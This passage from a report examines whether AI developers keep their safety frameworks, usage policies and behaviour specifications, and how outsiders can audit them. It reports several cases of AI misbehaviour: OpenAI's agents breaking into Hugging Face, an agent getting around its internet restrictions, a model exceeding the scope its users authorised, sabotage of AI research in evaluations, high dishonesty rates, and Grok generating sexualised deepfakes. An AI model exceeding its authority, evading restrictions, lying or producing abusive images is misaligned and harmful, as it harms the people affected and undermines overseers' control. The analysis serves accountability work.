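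Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of 480 decisions. Because about half the answers were positive, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. This implies a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of roughly 0.5, compared with about 0.75 for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Judging whether a company kept a vague promise is harder than judging whether it published a particular fact, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

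A company can score zero in this study without having broken its word, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish what they did. A company might protect its model weights very well but say little about it, because the details would help thieves. A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

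The study also can't show that the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. All the scores describe the companies at the end of 2024, before most of the laws and several of the frameworks existed, so they are a poor guide to conduct in 2026. The argument that a missing document is not a breach still applies to later disputes.

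### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out, because it was the first model to pass the warning thresholds on all of OpenAI's three cyber evaluations. In one of these, a set of simulated network attacks, it solved 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

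OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability. The requirement has no further condition. But in the same table's description of the risk, OpenAI explains that such a model could undermine the company's ability to track other dangers "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a capability on its watch list.

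The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI answered that they were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have. In the system card, it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

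Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode sponsored SB 53, so it had an interest in seeing the law enforced. But AI Lab Watch had no stake in a dispute when it wrote in 2025 that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI's framework also requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High or Critical in any tracked category. OpenAI can argue that this requirement might seem redundant if every High cyber model already needed such safeguards. But it also covers models that are High in biology or self-improvement, for which the main table doesn't mention misalignment, so both this requirement and the one for High cyber models have a purpose on the critics' reading.

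The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that could support a case for safety, so OpenAI could have put its evidence about autonomy into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to judge whether that evidence was strong enough. Instead, OpenAI treated the lack of autonomy as a reason it didn't need the report.

The evidence was mixed. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's position. But OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and it wrote in the model's system card that the cyber results suggested better "long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the model much better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research in simple simulations. It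 warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model can't do.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two halves of the rule. It took precautions on cyber capability because it couldn't rule out the danger, but went ahead on autonomy because it had no evidence of the danger. Either standard is defensible on its own, but this combination is hard to justify because the tests for autonomy were the weaker ones.

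The critics' stricter reading fits the framework's text better, and OpenAI has itself confirmed most of the relevant facts. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the system reviewed activity after it happened, and OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the stricter reading is right, OpenAI broke its commitment, unless its internal use was somehow not "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define.

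OpenAI could have avoided the argument by clarifying the rule earlier. In the card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, released in November 2025, it predicted that its models would reach the High cyber threshold in the near future. It explained what it intended the rule to mean about three months later, in the document released with the first model the rule affected. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported that some experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

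### Google and the Deep Think upgrade

On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of its specialised reasoning mode, which its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, called "a major upgrade". Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan got access through the Gemini app. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

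Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the Midas Project's complaint. She quotes Google's Frontier Safety Framework as promising an evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

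A week later, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published its model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). Swagath's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (2026) described the Deep Think upgrade as the new model's technical foundation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along, and that users apparently had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

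The rise in the ARC-AGI-2 score probably triggered the duty to test again, because the rule, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on an increase in performance, not danger, and Google itself called the upgrade major. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro does exaggerate the gain, since Deep Think is a special reasoning mode and its own earlier version would be the fairer baseline. The benchmark also tests reasoning through puzzles, not knowledge of weapons.

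If Google's second answer is accurate, the company may have fully met the duty to evaluate. The two answers are compatible, because a company can believe that the old tests are enough and run more anyway. But outsiders can't tell what the additional tests covered or when they took place, so the verdict on testing has to be "cannot be determined". Gallagher lists the case under "Evading the rules", which is stronger than this evidence supports.

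The complaint about publication is stronger. SB 53 requires companies to publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and Google pointed the public to the evaluation of an earlier model. If the upgrade ran on the model that became Gemini 3.1 Pro, the report came a week late. Google could resolve both questions by publishing the test dates and the exact version tested.

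### xAI and the limit on dishonesty

xAI's rule is the simplest of the three disputed commitments because it has a number. The framework of 20 August 2025 made it a condition of deployment that a model have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on a benchmark called MASK. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI counts a response as dishonest if the model holds a consistent belief and then explicitly contradicts it.

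Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9 per cent for a new coding model. xAI had tested the final version with the same safety instructions it used for customers, so a flawed early version couldn't explain the result. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the rate conflicted with xAI's rule and that xAI hadn't directly acknowledged breaking it.

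xAI did explain its decision in the card. It wrote that the model was meant for coding and wouldn't be widely used as a general assistant, so the result didn't "currently pose serious concerns". It also suggested that its safety training might partly explain the figure, because that training teaches the model to answer every request without clear intent to do something prohibited. A model trained that way may lie when pressed because it is obedient, which is a different problem from a model that deceives people for its own purposes.

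Neither explanation fits xAI's own rule. The framework has no exception for coding models, and xAI says in the card that customers can use this one as a general-purpose chat model. xAI's best defence is an earlier sentence in the framework, which refers to thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". If that sentence makes every threshold optional, xAI did not break a commitment, because the framework never committed it to anything. On an ordinary reading, though, xAI breached its framework. It faced no fine because SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

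The breach may have mattered little for safety. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by the same critic, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so the limit is a poor safeguard even if a company obeys it. Gallagher thinks the coding excuse gets the risk backwards, because a model that acts on its own in a software system has more opportunity to escape control than one that only chats. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they concern whether the rule was adequate, not whether xAI broke it.

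Gallagher reports that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a dishonesty rate of 49 per cent, just under the limit. (She writes "honesty rate" but evidently means dishonesty.) The limit may have led xAI to make the model more honest, or the result may be a coincidence.

### A single breach and a pattern

In all three disputes, the company and its critics agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether the rule covered the release. OpenAI said its model lacked autonomy, Google said its model was an old one, and xAI said its model was for coding. Each of these exemptions might be sensible, but the companies had not written them clearly into their rules in advance.

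A single release can reveal a breach, but checking whether a company is consistent requires comparing similar releases. The table therefore pairs each disputed release with another from the same company.

| Release | Commitment | Did it apply? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for High cyber models in large-scale internal use | No, because OpenAI rated the model below High | Had no duty under this rule |
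| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Same | Yes for the critics, no for OpenAI | Used monitoring that it called inadequate for a Safeguards Report |
| Deep Think upgrade, 12 February 2026 | Google: evaluate again after a material gain in performance | Probably | Cited tests of an earlier model, then said it had run more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a week later | Same | Yes | Published a separate model card |
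| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | xAI: dishonesty below 50 per cent on MASK | Yes | Released it at 71.9 per cent |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking, later | Same | Yes | Released it at 49 per cent |

OpenAI put the two releases in different capability classes, so they are not evidence of inconsistency. A better test would be how OpenAI treats another model rated High for cybersecurity but without proven autonomy. If that model got the full misalignment safeguards, it would be hard to see why GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need them.

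Google's two releases look more alike. If they shared an underlying model, then within a week Google documented one release as a new model and the other as an existing one. Fewer people could use Deep Think, which might justify lighter treatment, but only if the number of users mattered under Google's rule.

xAI's two releases fell on opposite sides of its limit and both went ahead. xAI clearly broke the rule in August, and its later compliance doesn't cancel that. But someone who looked only at Grok 4.1 Thinking would conclude that the limit was working. With two cases, nobody can tell whether xAI learned to respect the limit or would release a model whatever its score.

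### When a framework seems to change what a company does

Watchdogs look for broken promises, so their findings leave out cases where a framework made a company more careful. Those cases are harder to prove because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the framework. The evidence is stronger if the written rule called for the action beforehand and outsiders weren't already pressing the company to take it.

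The clearest case is probably Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, when it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. These included classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter protection for the model's weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold that required these safeguards. It said it applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

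The rule and the safeguards both existed before the model. No American state required them by law, the European duties would not take effect for more than two months, and no public scandal had forced Anthropic to act. The company was also resisting an incentive that its own policy had created. Holden Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, later described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

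There are two reasons for caution. Eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the policy so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet. Anthropic also released the model on schedule, with safeguards aimed at a narrow set of requests, which was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. The framework very likely shaped what Anthropic did and when, but this doesn't show that it could have stopped a release. Outsiders also can't rule out that the people who wrote the policy would have added similar protections without it.

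OpenAI gave up more in its decisions on GPT-6 Astra, but what caused them is less clear. The company paused some training in August 2026 and then classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The framework probably explains the limits on access better than it explains the pause. OpenAI began controlling access under its High threshold in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale. Customers who often used the riskier cyber functions had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. That was five months before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't have prompted the first controls, though it may well have made OpenAI apply them more strictly.

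OpenAI paused training after the incident, when it was under much more public scrutiny. In February, it had interpreted an unclear rule in the way that required less of it. In August and September, it accepted the Critical label on evidence that arguably fell short of the definition. The framework hadn't changed, so its text alone can't explain the different response. Astra was more capable than the earlier model, and OpenAI had just seen its agents attack another company. The framework provided a category and a set of responses, but OpenAI was probably more willing to use them because of the events of July.

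The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is even less clear. On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. The Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI a reason to stop such a release. It requires safeguards for Critical models to protect against misalignment, and one argument OpenAI can make for a model's safety is that it consistently follows instructions. The test results apparently undermined that argument.

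But OpenAI had other good reasons to hold the model back. A few days earlier, it had announced a wider pause after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, and a US senator was already investigating the July breach. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company might withhold it even without a safety framework. Without the advisory group's recommendation or some other record of the decision, outsiders can't tell which of these reasons led OpenAI to withhold the model.

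A useful comparison would be between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, for which OpenAI listed a system card addendum in October. If Terra passed the tests that Astra failed, that would be a reason to treat the two models differently. If Terra also failed those tests, or OpenAI never ran them on it, the company would need another reason.

### The decisions that outsiders don't see

Outsiders mostly check releases, because each has a date, a product and usually a document they can examine. Companies also use models internally, sometimes for months before the public hears of them. A model that writes code inside a company can affect the company's security and its next generation of models, even if no customer ever uses it. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about a rule for internal use, and critics could pursue it only because OpenAI had described its internal monitoring in the system card.

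According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators dropped a requirement from SB 53 that companies publish risk assessments for models they use internally. That left only the confidential summaries that companies send to the state. Incidents can reveal internal use, but only if someone notices them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were likely responsible.

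The missing cases can badly distort a breach rate. Suppose Birch, the invented company with the two similar models, makes ten releases and thirty internal deployments in a year. It breaks its rules in one of the releases and nine of the internal deployments. A watchdog that finds every public breach will report a rate of 10 per cent, while the true rate is 25 per cent. If Birch instead broke its rules less often in internal deployments than in releases, the reported rate would be too high.

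Ranking companies by their number of known breaches would also penalise those that disclose the most. Critics could identify xAI's breach because the company set a numerical limit, ran the test and published a result above the limit. They would have found no breach by a developer that set no limit or kept its result private. OpenAI publishes a lot, which partly explains why it both had the highest score in the White House study and is the subject of one of the best-documented disputes.

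Outsiders can also easily miss cases where a company showed restraint. If a safety committee rejects a dangerous model early in training, the company may not announce the decision or publish a system card, and the model may never appear on a dashboard. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had planned to release it and journalists found out that the company had changed its mind. Watchdogs may therefore be missing some of the strongest evidence that frameworks work, as well as some of the strongest evidence that they don't.

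Outside checkers can reduce bias in their findings by choosing which cases to examine before they look for violations. They could check every frontier release in a year against the same list of commitments, then publish which commitments companies kept, which they broke, and which cases were undetermined. This would give a fair measure of how often companies keep their commitments for public releases, but it would still cover only conduct that the company disclosed or an accident revealed.

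## How outsiders test whether usage and behaviour rules are applied evenly

A company releases a few models a year but applies its usage policy and behaviour specification constantly. The model answers or refuses each request, and the company's staff and software decide which accounts to close. Outsiders can test refusals by sending requests. They can't see why a company closed one customer's account and left another's open, so they depend on what the company publishes about those decisions.

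### Testing a model against its own specification

An adherence test starts with one rule from a published behaviour specification. The tester writes prompts that a model following the rule would answer differently from one that ignores it, collects the answers, and has people or another model judge them. A test of a rule against preachy refusals, for example, needs prompts that the model should refuse.

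In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first systematic audit of this kind. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and 23 from rules that Google's DeepMind wrote in 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow. For each statement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated scenarios and turned them into prompts. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, chosen to draw out both good and bad answers, and checked a small random sample by hand. Sixteen models from six developers then answered the 2,360 prompts.

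The main measure was "three-way consistency", in which a company's model answers prompts about the company's own rules and a model from the same company judges the answers. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a company's models should at least satisfy its rules when one of its own models is the judge. Anthropic scored 81.6 per cent, OpenAI 75.9 and Google 64. Averaging the verdicts of three judge models from different companies changed the scores little.

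These figures don't rank the companies fairly, because each was judged against its own rules and some rules are harder to follow than others. Google's score is based on rules for a different chatbot, so it is poor evidence that Google broke a promise about Gemini. The percentages also don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, since the researchers chose prompts to produce a range of answers.

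A model can score well on a specification that its developer never used. Anthropic's models did better overall on OpenAI's Model Spec than OpenAI's own models did. Much of the score must therefore reflect general good behaviour that any developer would want. *Constitutional Adherence*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's method, describes a test designed to separate this general good behaviour from adherence to Anthropic's constitution. An investigator model builds scenarios around 40 areas where following the constitution would mean acting differently from a generically well-behaved model. Each conversation gets a score from −3, a clear violation, to +3.

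OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses in every text-related part of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. The last two scores differ by about 12 prompts, which could easily be chance. The rise from 72 to 89 per cent is too large to be chance, but the Model Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models, so GPT-4o was tested partly on rules that didn't exist when it was made.

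An advantage of this test over SpecEval is that its writers knew what OpenAI meant by its rules. But OpenAI also chose the prompts and ran the test, and Guo and Wolfe say that the prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests. A score of 89 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how a model responds to someone who keeps trying to trick it, or how it behaves as a software agent. OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec, so the scores measure compliance with an older version.

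GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that some behaviours in a specification may have no matching test. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, checks models against the safety rules they state themselves. This could reveal a gap between how a model describes its rules and how it behaves, but a model's description of a rule is not a promise by the company.

### When a model is the judge

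Testing sixteen models on 2,360 prompts produces 37,760 answers, so researchers use models as judges, which introduces errors. Under one statement in the OpenAI specification that Ahmed and colleagues tested, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but also add a disclaimer and give only generic advice. Several models gave CPR instructions in an emergency, and the judges marked them as non-compliant because the judges applied the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. Ahmed and colleagues also blame the wording, so the low scores on this rule partly reflect bad drafting.

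Guo and Wolfe took more precautions. Each prompt came with a short note defining compliance in that case, and people labelled invented answers to check that the note led to the right verdict. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, then scored each real answer five times from 1 to 7. An answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

Taking the median of five scores reduces random error, but it can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, also scored highest. That may be because it follows the Model Spec best, but if it misreads a clause, it will probably make the same mistake when it answers and when it grades, and so pass its own error. Three-way consistency has the same weakness.

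If people grade a sample of the real answers, testers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct for it. The pass rate that the judge reports is:

reported rate = true rate × share of good answers it passes + (1 − true rate) × share of bad answers it passes

Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones. A model that complies 90 per cent of the time will have a reported rate of 83 per cent (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20), and one that complies 80 per cent of the time will have a reported rate of 76 per cent. The judge's errors make both models look worse and shrink the gap between them from ten points to seven. A tester who knows the two error rates can calculate the true compliance rates.

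The correction fails if the judge makes different errors with different models. GPT-4.1 did better than Claude under OpenAI's rule that refusals should typically be one sentence long, because its refusals were shorter and less judgemental. This was fair, since the rule was about length and tone. But a judge that preferred short answers under every rule would unfairly favour GPT-4.1, and a single pair of error rates wouldn't reveal that bias.

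### Matched pairs

A model could follow a rule in 90 per cent of cases and still treat people unfairly, if the other 10 per cent all involved one group. To test for this, researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter. One prompt might ask for a speech supporting a left-wing candidate and the other for a speech supporting a right-wing one. Other pairs might change the language of the request, or the religion of a person in a story. Political pairs are particularly relevant in the United States, where a federal rule calls for "unbiased" AI in government purchases.

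The company's own rules can help the tester decide which features shouldn't matter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that localising its consumer products should never override any principle above a "guideline", except to comply with the law. If ChatGPT applied one of those principles in English but not in Hindi, and no law required the difference, OpenAI would be breaking its own rule.

Suppose a tester sends 200 invented pairs to a model and gets these results:

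| | Version B refused | Version B answered |
|---|---|---|
| Version A refused | 50 | 30 |
| Version A answered | 12 | 108 |

The model refused version A in 80 pairs, or 40 per cent, and version B in 62, or 31 per cent. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 158 pairs where both versions got the same treatment. In the other 42 pairs, the model refused only one version. If the feature made no difference, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the tester would expect about 21 of each. The test measures how far the result is from that even split:

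(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 324 ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 7.7 or more only about once in 180 tests, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. We can't tell from the test which treatment was right. The model may have refused too many harmless requests in version A, or answered too many harmful ones in version B.

A result like this is weaker if the tester tried many features and reported only the largest gap. With twenty features, one would be expected to pass the 5 per cent mark by luck, so the tester should use a stricter standard. A common correction divides the 5 per cent by twenty, and 7.7 would then fall short. The 200 pairs also have to be reasonably independent. If the tester wrote ten requests and swapped twenty names into each, one oddly worded request could produce most of the gap.

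Models also usually answer with some randomness, so the same borderline prompt can be refused once and answered the next time. Some of the 42 uneven pairs would probably have been uneven even if the two prompts had been identical. This noise should affect both sides equally, so it doesn't create a false bias, but it can hide a small real one. A single pair of screenshots, the usual evidence in social media arguments, therefore proves very little. A tester can measure the noise by sending version A of each pair twice and counting how often the two answers differ.

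Updates to the model or its filters during a test can distort the results. If a tester sends version A of every request on Monday and version B on Tuesday, and the company loosens a filter overnight, the change will look like bias. Testers can avoid this by sending both versions close together and in random order. Even so, the result applies only to the model and filters in use that day.

Treatment that depends on the account is the hardest to test. A company may consider a customer's past requests, age, country or verified identity, as OpenAI does with Trusted Access for Cyber. A tester with two new accounts can find out how the model treats new accounts, but not whether a large business is treated more leniently than a student after the same suspicious requests, because only the company has the records that would show this.

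### Account bans and missing denominators

OpenAI and Anthropic have released reports on misuse they detected, such as influence operations and hacking attempts. Anthropic has also published counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. The misuse reports help outsiders learn how people misuse models, but they can't show whether similar customers got similar treatment, because the companies choose which cases to describe.

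Counts of bans and appeals mean little without the right denominator, the total that each count is a share of. Suppose Birch, the invented company from earlier sections, reports that in six months it closed 40,000 accounts, received 2,000 appeals and reopened 100 accounts. Birch could say that it reversed 0.25 per cent of its bans, while a critic could say that 5 per cent of the people who appealed were right. Neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans, because most people who lose an account may not appeal. Perhaps they don't know they can, or find it easier to open a new account.

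Birch could estimate its true rate of mistaken bans by having people who don't know the original outcome review a random sample of its bans. If they found that 25 of 500 were mistaken, about 2,000 of the 40,000 bans were probably wrong, twenty times the number it reversed. It would also need to sample accounts it left open, since a company can avoid wrongful bans by hardly banning anyone.

Measuring consistency requires another denominator, the number of accounts of each kind that Birch caught breaking the same rule. If it closed 300 of 1,000 individual accounts and 5 of 100 business accounts for similar violations, the rates would be 30 and 5 per cent. Outsiders couldn't see this difference from the total number of bans alone. Birch might have a good reason for it, since closing a business account can cut off thousands of employees because of one person's conduct.

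Figures on speed have a similar problem, because a platform could review reports quickly and still reject all the valid ones. In May 2026, the social media platform X, which shares an owner with Grok's developer, agreed to targets with Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. X would review reports of suspected illegal terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, but in October Ofcom said it still had concerns about how effectively X removed such content. Ofcom is checking X's figures against its own tests, which is a better safeguard than asking X for more figures.

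### Europe's record of moderation decisions

The European Union has tried to solve part of this problem for online platforms through Article 24 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires a platform to send each moderation decision, with a statement of reasons, to a European Commission database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that researchers previously had to study moderation mostly through summaries covering six months or more. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) lists some of what an entry records: the type of content, whether the platform considered it illegal or only against its own terms, whether software made the decision, and what the platform did, from adding a label to closing the account.

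*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) used these records to test consistency, analysing all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. It checked whether the entries were internally consistent and compared each platform's entries with those of the other platforms and with its own separate transparency reports. The platforms differed markedly in the kinds of content they restricted, the penalties they used, how fast they acted and how much they automated.

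The study could not treat all these differences as uneven enforcement, because some came from how thoroughly each platform filled in the form. All eight met the legal requirements, but most left out important optional details. The form also listed account suspension as a possible action but had no explicit way to report that a decision was aimed at an account rather than a particular post. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) adds that platforms often cite a breach of their terms without specifying which term or why, so two entries that look alike may concern very different posts.

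The database has no entries for posts that a platform left alone, so it can't show that the platform removed one post and kept an identical one. It does let researchers check a company's claims against its records of individual decisions. AI developers don't have to report their chatbots' refusals in a similar way, and those refusals happen in private conversations. A similar database for account bans would be more practical, because companies already record those decisions. It would need to include cases where a company found a violation and decided not to act, or it would have the same main flaw as the European one.

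### Grok's written ban and its image tool

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could post a photo of a real person and have xAI's chatbot Grok digitally undress that person. xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but Grok allowed both. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

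Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images it examined, 53 per cent showed people in "minimal attire". Of those, 81 per cent showed people who presented as women, and 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, so these figures also depend on a model's judgement. "Minimal attire" includes much that is legal, and posts that mention Grok aren't a random sample of requests to it. The study is still good evidence that such images were too common to be explained by a few isolated failures of a working safeguard.

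X first blamed the users. Its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X also said that it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible. Punishing users can help enforce a usage policy, but only if the company finds the offenders. It also comes after Grok has made the image, and often after other people have seen it, whereas a refusal by the model would have prevented the harm.

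xAI then blocked Grok from generating images of real people in revealing clothes, such as bikinis. The results were uneven. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects hadn't consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform. Leaving old images online is a different failure from making new ones, though both count against a promise to fix the problem.

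A matched-pair test can miss the kind of failure Reuters found. If a tester sent Grok the same photo twice, saying once that the woman had agreed to the edit and once that she hadn't, and Grok complied both times, the test would show no gap, even though consent should have changed the answer. Treating different cases alike is also inconsistent, and to detect it, testers need pairs in which the difference should change the answer.

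Vergnolle, a legal scholar, thinks xAI chose to remove safeguards or not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits allege that xAI lacked standard safeguards, but no court had accepted that claim by early December 2026. Whatever the motive, a written ban was of little use while the product carried out the requests it covered.

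### What the Grok inquiries have established

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under Britain's Online Safety Act. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service, took appropriate steps to keep such content from users, and removed it quickly. Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship. Ofcom says it doesn't tell platforms which posts to take down and judges only whether they took appropriate steps (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

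By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think so, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. The investigation has already led X to change its service, after Ofcom discovered that users who hadn't proved they were adults could sometimes see pornography there.

Ofcom couldn't investigate how the separate Grok app creates illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still agreed to some restrictions after talks with the regulator. It blocked people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tool, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. The same request can now get different answers in London and Paris. Different laws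 may justify the difference, but a tester who didn't know about the restrictions might report it as arbitrary.

On 26 January, the European Commission announced its own investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had already ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough connected to it. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find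 it harder to leave an AI tool out of their risk reports by treating it as a separate product.

That investigation was still open on 3 December. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also opened an inquiry. The California Department of Justice says the state's attorney general began one in January. Neither had announced a finding by early December. Nearly a year after the images appeared, regulators had obtained several changes to the products but had not ruled on whether X or xAI broke the law.

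On 2 December, an EU ban on AI systems that generate such images took effect under the AI Act. Providers may not sell a system in the EU without adequate technical safeguards to prevent it from making them. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it could have enforced the existing ones more vigorously. The new ban does add to them by covering the image generator itself, not only the platform that spreads the pictures. But the Commission is still taking comments on how to interpret the ban, and regulators will face the same problem of proving what a company's safeguards did on the day someone asked for an image.

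## What auditors can establish with inside access

A company's internal records usually show whether a safeguard was working on a particular day. Such records could also settle several disputes that outsiders couldn't. Google said it had run additional safety tests on its Deep Think upgrade, and a dated test log would show when it ran them and on which version of the model. Minutes of the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would show whether OpenAI relied on its framework or had other reasons. For Grok, an auditor would want the history of the image tool's settings, including who changed each filter and when.

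To check how a company uses its models internally, an auditor could compare its list of internal deployments with its records of computing use, and ask why any heavily used model is missing from the list. Interviews also help, since staff know about decisions that nobody wrote down.

Inside access doesn't settle every question. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could look for internal documents showing how OpenAI interpreted the disputed rule before its meaning mattered. If there were none, the auditor would have to choose an interpretation and defend it, as the outsiders did.

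### Adherence, adequacy and the model itself

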